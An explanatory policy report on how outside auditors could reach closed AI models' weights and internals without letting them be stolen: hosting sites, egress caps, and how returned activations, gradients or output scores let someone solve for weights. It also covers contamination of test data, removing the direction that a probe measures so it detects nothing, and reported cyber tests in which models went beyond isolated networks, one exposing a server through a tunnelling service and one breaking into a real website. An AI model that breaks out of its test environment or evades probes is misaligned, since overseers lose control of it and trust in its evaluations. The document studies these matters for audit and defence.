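At least one government laboratory has run a closed model on its own computer. In January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory said at the time that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network. By 28 August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on that network. Researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms the installation.

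The weights reached Los Alamos in locked briefcases with armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The public statements leave out whether the laboratory's own administrators can open the weight files or only staff from OpenAI and Microsoft can. This matters for any later audit.

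Los Alamos installed the model to use it in research. Its announcement mentions ageing plutonium and safeguards against biological threats, and the agency in charge of the three laboratories wants help with analysing data and designing experiments. None of the public statements mentions an audit, or any work on the model's activations or weights. OpenAI and Los Alamos have also developed tests of how safely scientists can use AI models in a biology laboratory, but these tests cover how people work with a model's answers and need no access to its internals.

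Anthropic has worked with the same agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists have red-teamed Claude models in a classified setting by trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of them. This too was a test of the models' answers. It doesn't show that the agency held a copy of the weights, because a cloud company can also run a classified service. A public body can have a model to itself without holding the weights. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate instance of ChatGPT for the laboratory's staff, which runs in Microsoft's cloud.

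Venado shows that a developer will let its weights leave its own data centres when it trusts the host and wants the deal. Few public bodies could match Los Alamos's armed guards, security-cleared staff and classified network. Government ownership doesn't guarantee safety either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

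The government bodies that specialise in testing AI are in a weaker position. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is publicly known to hold a copy of a closed model's weights. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to RUSI, and the American center has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2024 the UK institute and Anthropic tried out a method for testing a model while each side kept its own data secret, but they used GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download.

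Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), who report that trial in *Double Blind Evals*, say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Half of them work at Google, so they probably know that company's practice better than its competitors'. They add that many evaluators receive weights for other work, such as probing and steering, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, including its employees. This fits the finding by Charnock and colleagues that no outside evaluator had publicly piloted white-box access to a closed model.

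The US government may soon get more access. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary previews, in which the government would see certain models before any other outside partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the criteria for choosing the models are classified and that there is no public description of what a preview involves. It could mean a copy of the weights or only an early user account.

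Ten days after the order, the US commerce secretary told Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own staff. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulty of complying. If a British institute or an international facility had been hosting the models, the directive would presumably have barred its foreign staff from using them. A government that worries about foreign users is also unlikely to let a copy of the weights leave the country, because it would then have little control over it. These constraints favour a host in the United States for closed American models, however secure the alternatives are.

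### A shared site for several developers

NDIF's largest machine is at NCSA, a university supercomputing centre. Such centres serve researchers from many institutions, who connect over the internet and run their own programs on shared computers. This arrangement is fine for public models, since RAND sees no value in guarding copies of weights that anyone can download. For secret weights, it conflicts with SL3, which calls for dedicated machines, few people with access and a narrow interface to the weights. It conflicts even more with SL4, which calls for isolated storage and few outside connections.

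Venado's history suggests that one machine can't easily serve both open research and closed models. In its first year it was used for open research on materials, disease and the energy grid. Los Alamos then moved it to the classified network, as it says it had always planned, and only afterwards ran o3 on it. The laboratory planned another machine for 2026 to keep basic science going. A neutral facility would likewise need a separate building, or at least a separate system, rather than a few machines in a university cluster.

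The main reason to have only one such site is the expense. Most security costs are fixed, so an isolated network, guards and a round-the-clock security team cost about as much for five models as for one. There are also few people with experience of defending systems against intelligence agencies. Sharing a site also limits the number of copies. If five developers each gave their weights to four auditing bodies, there would be 20 extra copies at four sites, and the weights would be only as safe as the least careful site. One shared facility would hold only five extra copies. For SL2 and above, RAND similarly advises organisations to keep all their copies on a few closely monitored systems.

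But a single successful attack on the shared site could then take all five models. Suppose five separate hosts each held one developer's weights and faced a 2% chance of theft a year. Thieves would take an average of 0.1 models a year, the same as from a shared site with a 2% chance of theft. The shared site, however, would have a 2% chance each year of losing all five at once. With separate hosts and independent attacks, that chance would be about three in a billion. The real chance would be higher, because a state that discovers a flaw in widely used software can exploit it at all five hosts, but it would still be far below 2%.

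The 2% would change too. Pooled money should lower it, but having more to steal should attract stronger attackers and raise it. RAND's security levels help to show which effect might be larger. SL4 is meant to stop state agencies' standard operations, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority ones. A state might treat a host with one company's model as a standard target, but a building that holds the best models of several companies would be an obvious priority. It might therefore need SL5 from the start, which RAND thought impossible in 2024. The developers keep their weights, code and researchers in one organisation, so they are presumably already priority targets, and they seem to be operating well below SL5. If that is acceptable, it is hard to argue that a shared site must reach SL5 before anyone uses it.

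The facility could also limit how much an attacker could steal in one break-in by giving each developer's model its own machines, network and administrators, and sharing only the building, guards and security team. Encrypted hardware might keep even the administrators from reading the weights. An attacker would then need to break into each system separately, unless they went through someone in the shared security team.

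The facility could also delete each model when its audit ends. If the risk of theft were spread evenly through the year, a site with a 10% chance of theft per year would have about a 0.8% chance during an audit of 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice. That assumption is doubtful for state attackers. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind such attacks stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, so an intruder might already be in place when the weights arrive.

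## What the returned results reveal about the weights

Even if a host guards the weight files perfectly, the results it sends to auditors can reveal part of the model. The weights determine every activation, so someone who collects enough activations can infer the weights from them. How much they can recover depends mainly on which numbers the host returns and how many.

### How activations give a layer away

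Take a unit with two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −1, and suppose an outsider can see the inputs and the activation but not the weights. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 0.5, and inputs of 2 and 4 give −3. If *a* and *b* are the unknown weights, then

3*a* + *b* = 0.5 and 2*a* + 4*b* = −3.

The only solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1. The two observations have to be independent. Inputs of 6 and 2, for example, would only double the first equation and give the outsider no new information.

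A whole linear layer works the same way. It computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is a list of *n* inputs, *y* is the list of outputs and *W* is a table of weights. Each output has its own *n* unknown weights, so *n* independent pairs of *x* and *y* determine all of *W*. One run of the model produces a pair for every token at every layer. Recovering the weights of a layer with 16,384 inputs, the width of Llama-3.1-405B, therefore takes at least 16,384 tokens, or about 33 conversations of 500 tokens.

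Gradients and edited activations reveal the weights even more directly. In the example, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.05, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5, which is the weight itself. A user who can set activations can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the outputs are then a column of *W*.

Weights are harder to recover from real models because these models do more than multiply by weights. Between linear layers they apply simple non-linear functions, such as turning negative numbers into zero, rescale the numbers, and mix in information from earlier tokens. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs of a whole block of these steps can't write down simple equations for the weights inside it. In this respect vLLM-Lens, which returns only the running total passed from block to block, is safer than NNsight, which lets researchers read the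 inputs and outputs of a single linear layer. Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. Similar prompts produce similar activations, so the equations are nearly copies of one another, and small rounding errors become large errors in the weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) overcame these obstacles for two small models. Their paper, *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, studies a kind of encrypted computing in which the customer's machine does part of the arithmetic and so receives activations from every linear layer. To protect the weights, the server shuffles each list of activations before sending it. Li and colleagues put the lists into a common order and then solved the equations above.

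Li and colleagues recovered close approximations of the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using queries that would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text, was 21.11 for the original GPT-2 and 47.92 for the copy, but at most six minutes of further training brought the copy to 21.15. The attack assumes that the customer knows the model's architecture, and they expect accuracy to fall as models grow. They tested nothing near the size of a current commercial model. Shuffling the returned numbers would be a poor defence for an audit, because a probe works only if each number keeps its place.

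Non-linear blocks can also leak information about their weights if the user controls the inputs. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) studied feed-forward blocks, in which a non-linear function sits between two linear layers. Using only chosen inputs and the block's raw outputs, it recovered the directions of the hidden weights with an average alignment of about 0.92 for one common non-linear function and 0.94 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary API does not give customers this access to a single block, but a service built for internals research might.

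Without access to a model's internals, full recovery of the weights still works only on tiny networks. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used only predicted labels to recover, almost completely, networks 16 units wide with four or six hidden layers. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its attack "assisted" extraction because the attack also reads hidden activations and gradients.

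### What customers could once recover from output scores

Before 2024, customers of commercial APIs could recover part of a closed model without seeing any activations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) demonstrated this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If there are 2,048 final activations and 50,000 tokens, each list of 50,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of that table, whatever the prompt. A customer who collects 3,000 lists will find that only 2,048 of them are independent, which reveals the model's width, the number of final activations. The customer can also recover the table itself, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

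OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full lists of probabilities by raising different tokens into the top five.

Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used API outputs to recover the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also spent $200 to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's final layer would cost about $2,000, but did not extract it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently exploited the same weakness and estimated the width of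 gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

The final layer is a small part of a model, about 0.4% of the weights in Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (8,192 × 32,000, or about 262 million). Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because non-linear steps separate them from it. An interface that returns the input and output activations of each linear layer would remove that obstacle.

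OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss possible defences, including removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, and forbidding customers to use logit bias and probabilities in the same request, a combination that makes the attack ten times cheaper. Each defence takes something away from honest users, since researchers use logit bias to constrain a model's answers or to imitate fine-tuning. Output probabilities were also among the core features that Bucknall and Trager wanted in a research API.

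### Which results are safer to return

A host can return summaries, such as probe scores, instead of raw activations. A probe score is one number per prompt, but it may be computed from 16,384 activations. A user who runs 16,384 different probes on the same prompt can solve for every activation with the same kind of equations as before, so probe scores are safe only while there are few of them.

Averages have a similar weakness. If *y* = *Wx* holds for each prompt, it also holds for the average *y* and the average *x*. Averaging over 1,000 prompts therefore still gives a thief one valid pair, instead of 1,000. A thief with 16,384 independent pairs of averages can calculate the layer's weights.

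The host could also return a low-dimensional projection, for example ten fixed combinations of the 16,384 activations. This reveals only how the layer affects those ten combinations. If users can choose ten new combinations for each request, they can rebuild the full list in 1,639 requests. The host has to fix the combinations in advance or count what each user has received across all requests.

Even one number can reveal a secret about a model, since the length of a list of activations gives the model's width, which often correlates with its total size. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) warn in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weight files or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive. The two work with a company that rents out secure enclaves, so they have an interest in the matter.

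### What a cap on outgoing data stops

Bau's proposed cap on data leaving a shared facility is an egress limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit works against any method of theft, because if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

The open model GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. At one byte each, the weights take up 744 gigabytes, so copying them at 1 gigabyte a day would take just over two years. Over the four weeks of a 20-business-day audit, a thief could take 28 gigabytes, less than 4% of the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines the danger that a thief can speed this up by compressing the weights first. If the weights shrank to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 186 days. Bau's cap covers all users together. If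 each user could take 1 gigabyte a day, ten accomplices could copy the uncompressed weights in about 74 days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limits, which it describes as rate limits, quotas and enforced formats on every outgoing channel. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a physical limit on bandwidth around the machines that hold the weights, so that the limit still works if other defences fail. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted storage devices.

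A cap on volume does much less to prevent partial theft of the weights. Recovering the final layer of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes 8,192 lists of 32,000 scores. At two bytes per score, that is about half a gigabyte, which is within one day's allowance. The model's width fits in a few bytes, so no practical cap can keep it secret.

A cap also does little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Even 1 gigabyte of text is about 250 million tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. RUSI cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale querying. Withholding internals from auditors doesn't prevent distillation, because ordinary customers can attempt it. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting weights through an API adds much to the danger that distillation already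 poses.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes stricter caps on outgoing data because text is much easier to compress than weights. A host that mostly serves text could then set a very low cap without affecting its customers. Activations are lists of numbers and presumably compress poorly, so an auditor who exports them would reach the cap before those customers did.

### What the defences cost the auditor

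Hosts have five usual defences, and they can combine them.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the analysis beside the model | Collecting raw activations | Use of their own machines and tools |
| Return only summaries | Solving for weights | Rare cases, and the chance to recheck the data |
| Review code before it runs | Disguised requests for weights | Time, and the secrecy of the method |
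| Log queries | Theft spread over many requests | Secrecy of the test prompts |
| Cap the volume | Copying the whole model | Large datasets |

Code review may slow auditors down the most. Trask and colleagues, who ran evaluations on encrypted hardware, report that legal agreements and code review now delay such work more than computing does. Reviewers also have to check requests in combination, because a user can get data out through several operations that each look harmless. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The standard would let interpretability researchers run only code that has been tested and signed in advance.

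Logs help the host notice such combinations, but a thief can spread requests over several accounts. To catch this, the host has to pool all its users' records, which Carlini and colleagues warn is a privacy risk. They also note that attackers have often evaded tools for detecting malicious queries.

Auditors can still train probes fairly well under all five defences. The auditor submits code for review, and the server then trains the probe. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, a separate probe for each of the 126 layers would total only about 4 megabytes. Goyal and colleagues found that probes often fail on kinds of lies missing from their training data, so the auditor will want to examine the probe's mistakes. The raw activations for the last token of the 50 worst mistakes come to 1.6 megabytes. A host that releases a little raw data therefore gives the auditor a good way to check the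 probe at little risk.

Steering also needs little outgoing data, because the auditor changes activations on the server and reads the model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It says testers have already used steering in this way on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the host also returned raw scores or activations, steering would give a thief control over a layer's inputs.

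The search suffers much more when the auditor wants to find out what concepts a model represents without knowing in advance what to look for. A common method is to train a second network that breaks each activation list into a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

The activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-405B on 100 million tokens of text come to about 3.3 terabytes, which would take nine years to download at 1 gigabyte a day. The auditor can train the second network on the server instead, but downloading a dictionary of 100,000 directions still takes more than three days. The auditor could leave the dictionary there too, but the search is a long series of small questions, each depending on the last answer. If every question needs new code and a reviewer takes a day to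 approve it, 200 questions take 200 working days. Reviewers will also want to know the purpose of each request, which the auditor often can't say yet.

Summaries may hide the behaviour an auditor is looking for if only a rare phrase triggers it. If a direction has an activation of 50 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average is 0.005. The host could return the strongest examples instead of the average, but this works only for directions the auditor already knows to ask about.

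A secure room of the kind Casper and colleagues proposed would suit this work better. The auditor could look at any activation on the host's screens and run new code immediately, but would take out only a short set of findings and could not memorise terabytes of numbers. Confidentiality agreements would have to protect the architecture, because the room does not.

### Who sets the limit and who reviews requests

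When the developer is the host, it writes the limits, reviews the requests and bears the loss if the weights leak. It gains less from a good audit, and a bad finding may embarrass it. It can therefore refuse too many requests even in good faith. An employee who approves a request that leaks weights will be in serious trouble, but refusing a harmless request will usually lead only to a complaint.

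*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes many providers as hesitant to grant deep access because of security. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. An auditor often can't tell whether a provider refuses access because of sincere worries about security or to avoid scrutiny.

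The developer has two advantages as a reviewer. It knows which details of the model are secret, and if it is the only host, it can add up everything outsiders have received. Reviewers elsewhere may block a harmless request or approve a damaging one because they don't know what is unusual about the model. They would probably need the developer's advice, which would give the developer some influence over the decision.

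A government institute with its own copy of the model can avoid most of the problem for its own staff. They can search through terabytes of activations on site, and only their report leaves the building. This is a large advantage over any remote service for open-ended searches. Outside researchers it admits would still face its limits and reviewers. Officials have their own reason to be strict, since a leak could end the voluntary cooperation through which they get models.

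A neutral facility has no stake in an audit's findings and needs researchers to use it, but it also needs developers to supply models. It might lose one user if it wrongly refuses a request, but it might lose every closed model it has if there is a leak. A developer would also probably insist on a contractual cap on returned results before handing over a copy, so the facility might only be enforcing the developer's limit. Its main advantage is that it could apply the same published rules to every developer's model and report how many requests it refuses.

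Better technology would leave less to the reviewers' judgement, but little of it is in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing secure auditing infrastructure falls short of what is possible. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface with controls on what leaves, but says the design still needs to be implemented and tested. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain has demonstrated access controls of this kind on encrypted hardware, using an open model.

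Any host could make refusals less arbitrary by agreeing on an allowance for returned data before the audit begins. An allowance of 1% of a 744-gigabyte model would be 7.4 gigabytes, far more than the probe experiment needs. A second rule could limit users to a tenth of the pairs that would determine any one layer. A thief would then know how the layer treats a tenth of the possible directions, although these might include the ones the model uses most. If several hosts held copies of the same model, they would need a shared count, because ten accomplices at ten hosts could otherwise collect a tenth each.

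## Whether the host can read the auditor's queries or change the model

The logs and code reviews that protect the weights also let the host read everything the auditor does. Trask and colleagues distinguish two risks of computing on someone else's machine. The operator can read the data, which breaches privacy, and can run a different program from the one the user asked for and pass off the results as genuine, which breaches what they call veracity. An auditor faces both risks, because the host can read the test and run it on a different model from the one the public uses.

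### What a request for internals gives away

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations differ when it lies. With black-box access, the auditor sends 10,000 prompts, and the host has to guess what they are for. An auditor who trains a probe on the host's server also sends a label for each example ("lie" or "honest"), the layer number and the training code, so the host has the hypothesis and the finished probe too. If the auditor tries layers 40, 60 and 80 and then uses only layer 60, the host also learns where the probe worked.

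The auditor could hide the labels by downloading the activations and training the probe on its own computers. For one layer of Llama-3.1-405B and 10,000 prompts, this is the 328-megabyte download described earlier. To hide the layer as well, the auditor could ask for ten layers and use one, but the download would be 3.3 gigabytes, more than three days' allowance under Bau's proposed cap. A strict cap therefore protects the weights but exposes the labels and the choice of layer to the host, because it forces the auditor to run the analysis on the server. The host sees the prompts wherever the analysis runs.

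### What a host could do with the test

Test questions can end up in the training data of a later model, which researchers call contamination. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of those papers, the survey found, researchers may have leaked test data to OpenAI by using the models under terms that didn't rule out training on their conversations. The survey estimated that OpenAI could have used 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, but outsiders don't know how many it did use.

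Trask and colleagues cite two studies that look for contamination in the models themselves. Xu and others (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and others (2026) found that contamination inflates scores, and does so more when more data leaks or the model is larger. For example, if a model can solve 40 of 100 questions, and 20 of the 100 leak and it memorises the answers, its expected score rises to 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous skills, but safer than it is on a test of honesty or refusals.

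None of this proves that a host has copied an auditor's secret test. Many benchmarks are on the public web, so any company that collects training data can pick them up by accident. But the evidence suggests that good intentions are not enough to keep test data out of training. Rajore and colleagues point out that developers find it hard to recognise test data and filter it out. For example, a filter that looks for exact copies would miss a translation, although a model that has memorised the English version may be able to answer the translated one.

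A developer can also use the test to remove the symptom and leave the cause. Casper and colleagues raised this problem for tests of outputs, but a probe gives the developer an even more precise target. A probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations. With activations *h* = (3, 1) and probe weights *w* = (2, −1), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A developer who knows *w* can subtract the part of *h* that the probe measures:

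*h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w* = (3, 1) − (5/5)(2, −1) = (1, 2),

which scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The same formula gives zero for every other input too, so the probe no longer detects anything. The model may still lie, and its activations may still show this in some other combination of numbers. A developer could get a similar result less crudely by penalising high probe scores in training, perhaps sincerely believing that this makes the model more honest. An auditor who keeps the probe secret can use it again on the next version.

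The third harm comes from the test material. To train a probe for knowledge of biological weapons, an auditor may need examples of correct answers, which would be dangerous if anyone else obtained them. According to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's o3 for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. Auditors can't send tests based on classified knowledge to a company's ordinary servers.

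Test material can also escape through the model. OpenAI (2026) reported that in a cyber test at the UK institute in July 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol used a tunnelling service to connect a server in the test environment to the public internet. The server held code for exploiting a known software flaw. The set-up didn't work, and investigators found no sign that any real system had contacted it.

### Which model answered

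The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a model can change without the tester noticing. Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and its own apps sent flagged prompts to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of tasks where prompts were rerouted to Opus 4.8.

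Customers who used the API got a refusal instead, unless they had asked for Opus 4.8 as a substitute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substitute and 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Anthropic switched models as a safety measure, not to deceive anyone, but a host that wanted to deceive an auditor could use the same mechanism and leave out the log.

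Auditors sometimes knowingly test a model that differs from the public one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. OpenAI also switches off some safeguards for cyber tests, to measure what the model can do without them. In these cases, the auditor needs to know exactly which version produced each result and how it differs from the public version.

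Comparing hashes of the weights would partly settle whether the model has been changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under a modern function. The developer would hash the weights that serve its customers, and someone would hash the weights on the audit machine. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. At 1 gigabyte a second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B would take less than 14 minutes.

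A remote auditor usually can't confirm which model is running by checking a hash of its weights. The auditor's computer only receives the hash as text, and a host that runs the wrong model can send the right hash. Asking the server to compute the hash doesn't help, because the host controls the server. The auditor's own code can't compute it either if the host blocks outside programs from reading the weight files, as it should.

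Even if the developer reports the hash honestly, it covers only the weights. With Fable 5, the weights could have matched while Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. The auditor would also need hashes of the software around the model, including its filters, its hidden instructions and the rules that decide which model gets a prompt. A mismatch may also be harmless, because companies often round the weights to save memory, which changes the hash but may barely change the behaviour. The developer would therefore have to give a hash for each version in use.

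Remote auditors can still catch some changes to the model. They can choose 100 reference prompts at the start, save the activations for each prompt's last token at one layer, then repeat the request every day and compare the results. That takes about 3.3 megabytes a day for a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B. Running the model on different chips changes the activations slightly, but retraining it would probably change them much more. The check can't detect a host that served the wrong model from the start. A host that recognised the reference prompts could also evade the check by sending only those prompts to the original model.

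### Contracts that forbid keeping the test

Auditors who use a company's machines mostly rely on a promise called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request. Its staff can't review them, and it doesn't train on business customers' data unless those customers agree. The main exception is for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

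Outside testers can't always get this protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists zero data retention "where needed" among the things the company has provided. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers could have it on request if it was technically feasible, which was not always the case for new models before release. Secret tests are most valuable before release, because the developer can still change the model. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it would ask its testers whether it could keep their records. Neither company reported giving testers direct access to activations or weights, so their answers concern only prompts and outputs.

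The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its 2025 post mainly protect OpenAI. They count the tester's work product as OpenAI's confidential information, and none of them limits what OpenAI may do with the tester's prompts, though unpublished clauses may.

A contract for internals research would have to cover the labels, code, saved activations and trained probes as well as the prompts and responses, along with any copies in error logs or backups. A service like NDIF holds the researcher's code while it waits in the queue, and the results until the researcher collects them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises business customers to ask similar questions about logs, usage data and safety signals, and about who holds the encryption keys.

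The larger weakness is that the auditor can't see a breach. If some of the test reaches the training data by accident, the only trace may be a slightly higher score for the next model, which looks like progress. Trask and colleagues therefore argue that contracts and zero-logging systems could fail to prevent accidental leaks. This is a notable admission because many of the team work at Google, which would be the other party to such a contract.

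### ARC Prize's two secret sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, assumes that its agreements with AI companies may not keep its test tasks secret. It publishes some tasks and keeps the others in two sets. In its second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, each set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their companies' APIs. ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every company but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. Only a few trusted people can see the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses to score its competition. Competitors submit their systems, which run without an internet connection, so the tasks never go to a model's developer.

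ARC Prize limits the damage from leaks by releasing a new benchmark roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between a model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so memorisation should raise the public score first. If the gap narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked too.

This check can only detect large leaks. If six of the 120 semi-private tasks leaked and a model that had failed them now solved them, its score would rise by 5 points. But the score of a model that solves about half of such tasks would vary by about 4.6 points anyway, depending on which tasks were in the set. The check also stops working when models get nearly everything right. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in November 2026, which leaves hardly any gap to watch.

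*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, rather than rely on a contract, because Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize listed verified scores for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but the list doesn't give the data terms.

An auditor could copy the two-set system by using disposable prompts on a developer's machines and saving the best ones for a host that the developer doesn't control. But a fully private set only works if the model is moved to where the prompts are kept, and owners of closed models rarely allow that. Secret prompts would also run out faster in internals research, because the host has to run, and therefore sees, every prompt used to train or check a probe.

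### Why the host wants logs

Hosts have good reasons to keep records. As the previous section showed, a thief can spread requests for weights over many days and accounts, and a host that deletes each request can't add them up. OpenAI similarly argues that some harmful intentions of any kind only become clear across several interactions, for example when someone keeps probing the safeguards or describes an attack as routine research.

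Anthropic defended its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and related models as a protection against misuse and cyberattacks. It says that a tamper-proof log records every time staff look at the stored data, and that it deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. This would do little to reassure an auditor who tests for dangerous capabilities, because the safety systems look for exactly the kind of prompts such tests use. Vals AI found this when Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic would therefore be most likely to keep the most sensitive tests on its servers for longer than 30 days.

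Customers objected, and Anthropic offered a compromise. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. Software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI staff receive only the type and severity of any alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

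Auditors could use such a system, but the developer could still learn from an alert marked "biology, severe" what the auditor is testing, though not the questions. Both systems also monitor prompts and answers for misuse, whereas a host of internals research would also need software to detect attempts to solve for the weights, and that software would have to examine the auditor's code.

Incidents in summer 2026 gave developers another argument for close monitoring. During the UK institute's cyber test, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the simulated network in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. At Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

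According to OpenAI, the testers discovered both incidents. The UK institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This suggests the auditor can keep the logs and do the monitoring. But the institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, and a developer with its own live logs might have known sooner. Neither case involved internals research, where a model usually has no tools for reaching outside systems.

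OpenAI responded on 4 August by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. It planned to look at how it agrees the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. The announcement set no new rules, and its list of topics doesn't include the secrecy of testers' prompts. Stricter monitoring would presumably mean more logging.

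On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's conditions include robust security practices, and assessors may have to do the most sensitive work in its offices, according to 杨's *OpenAI新举措* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. The main change since the summer has thus been to bring assessors inside the company.

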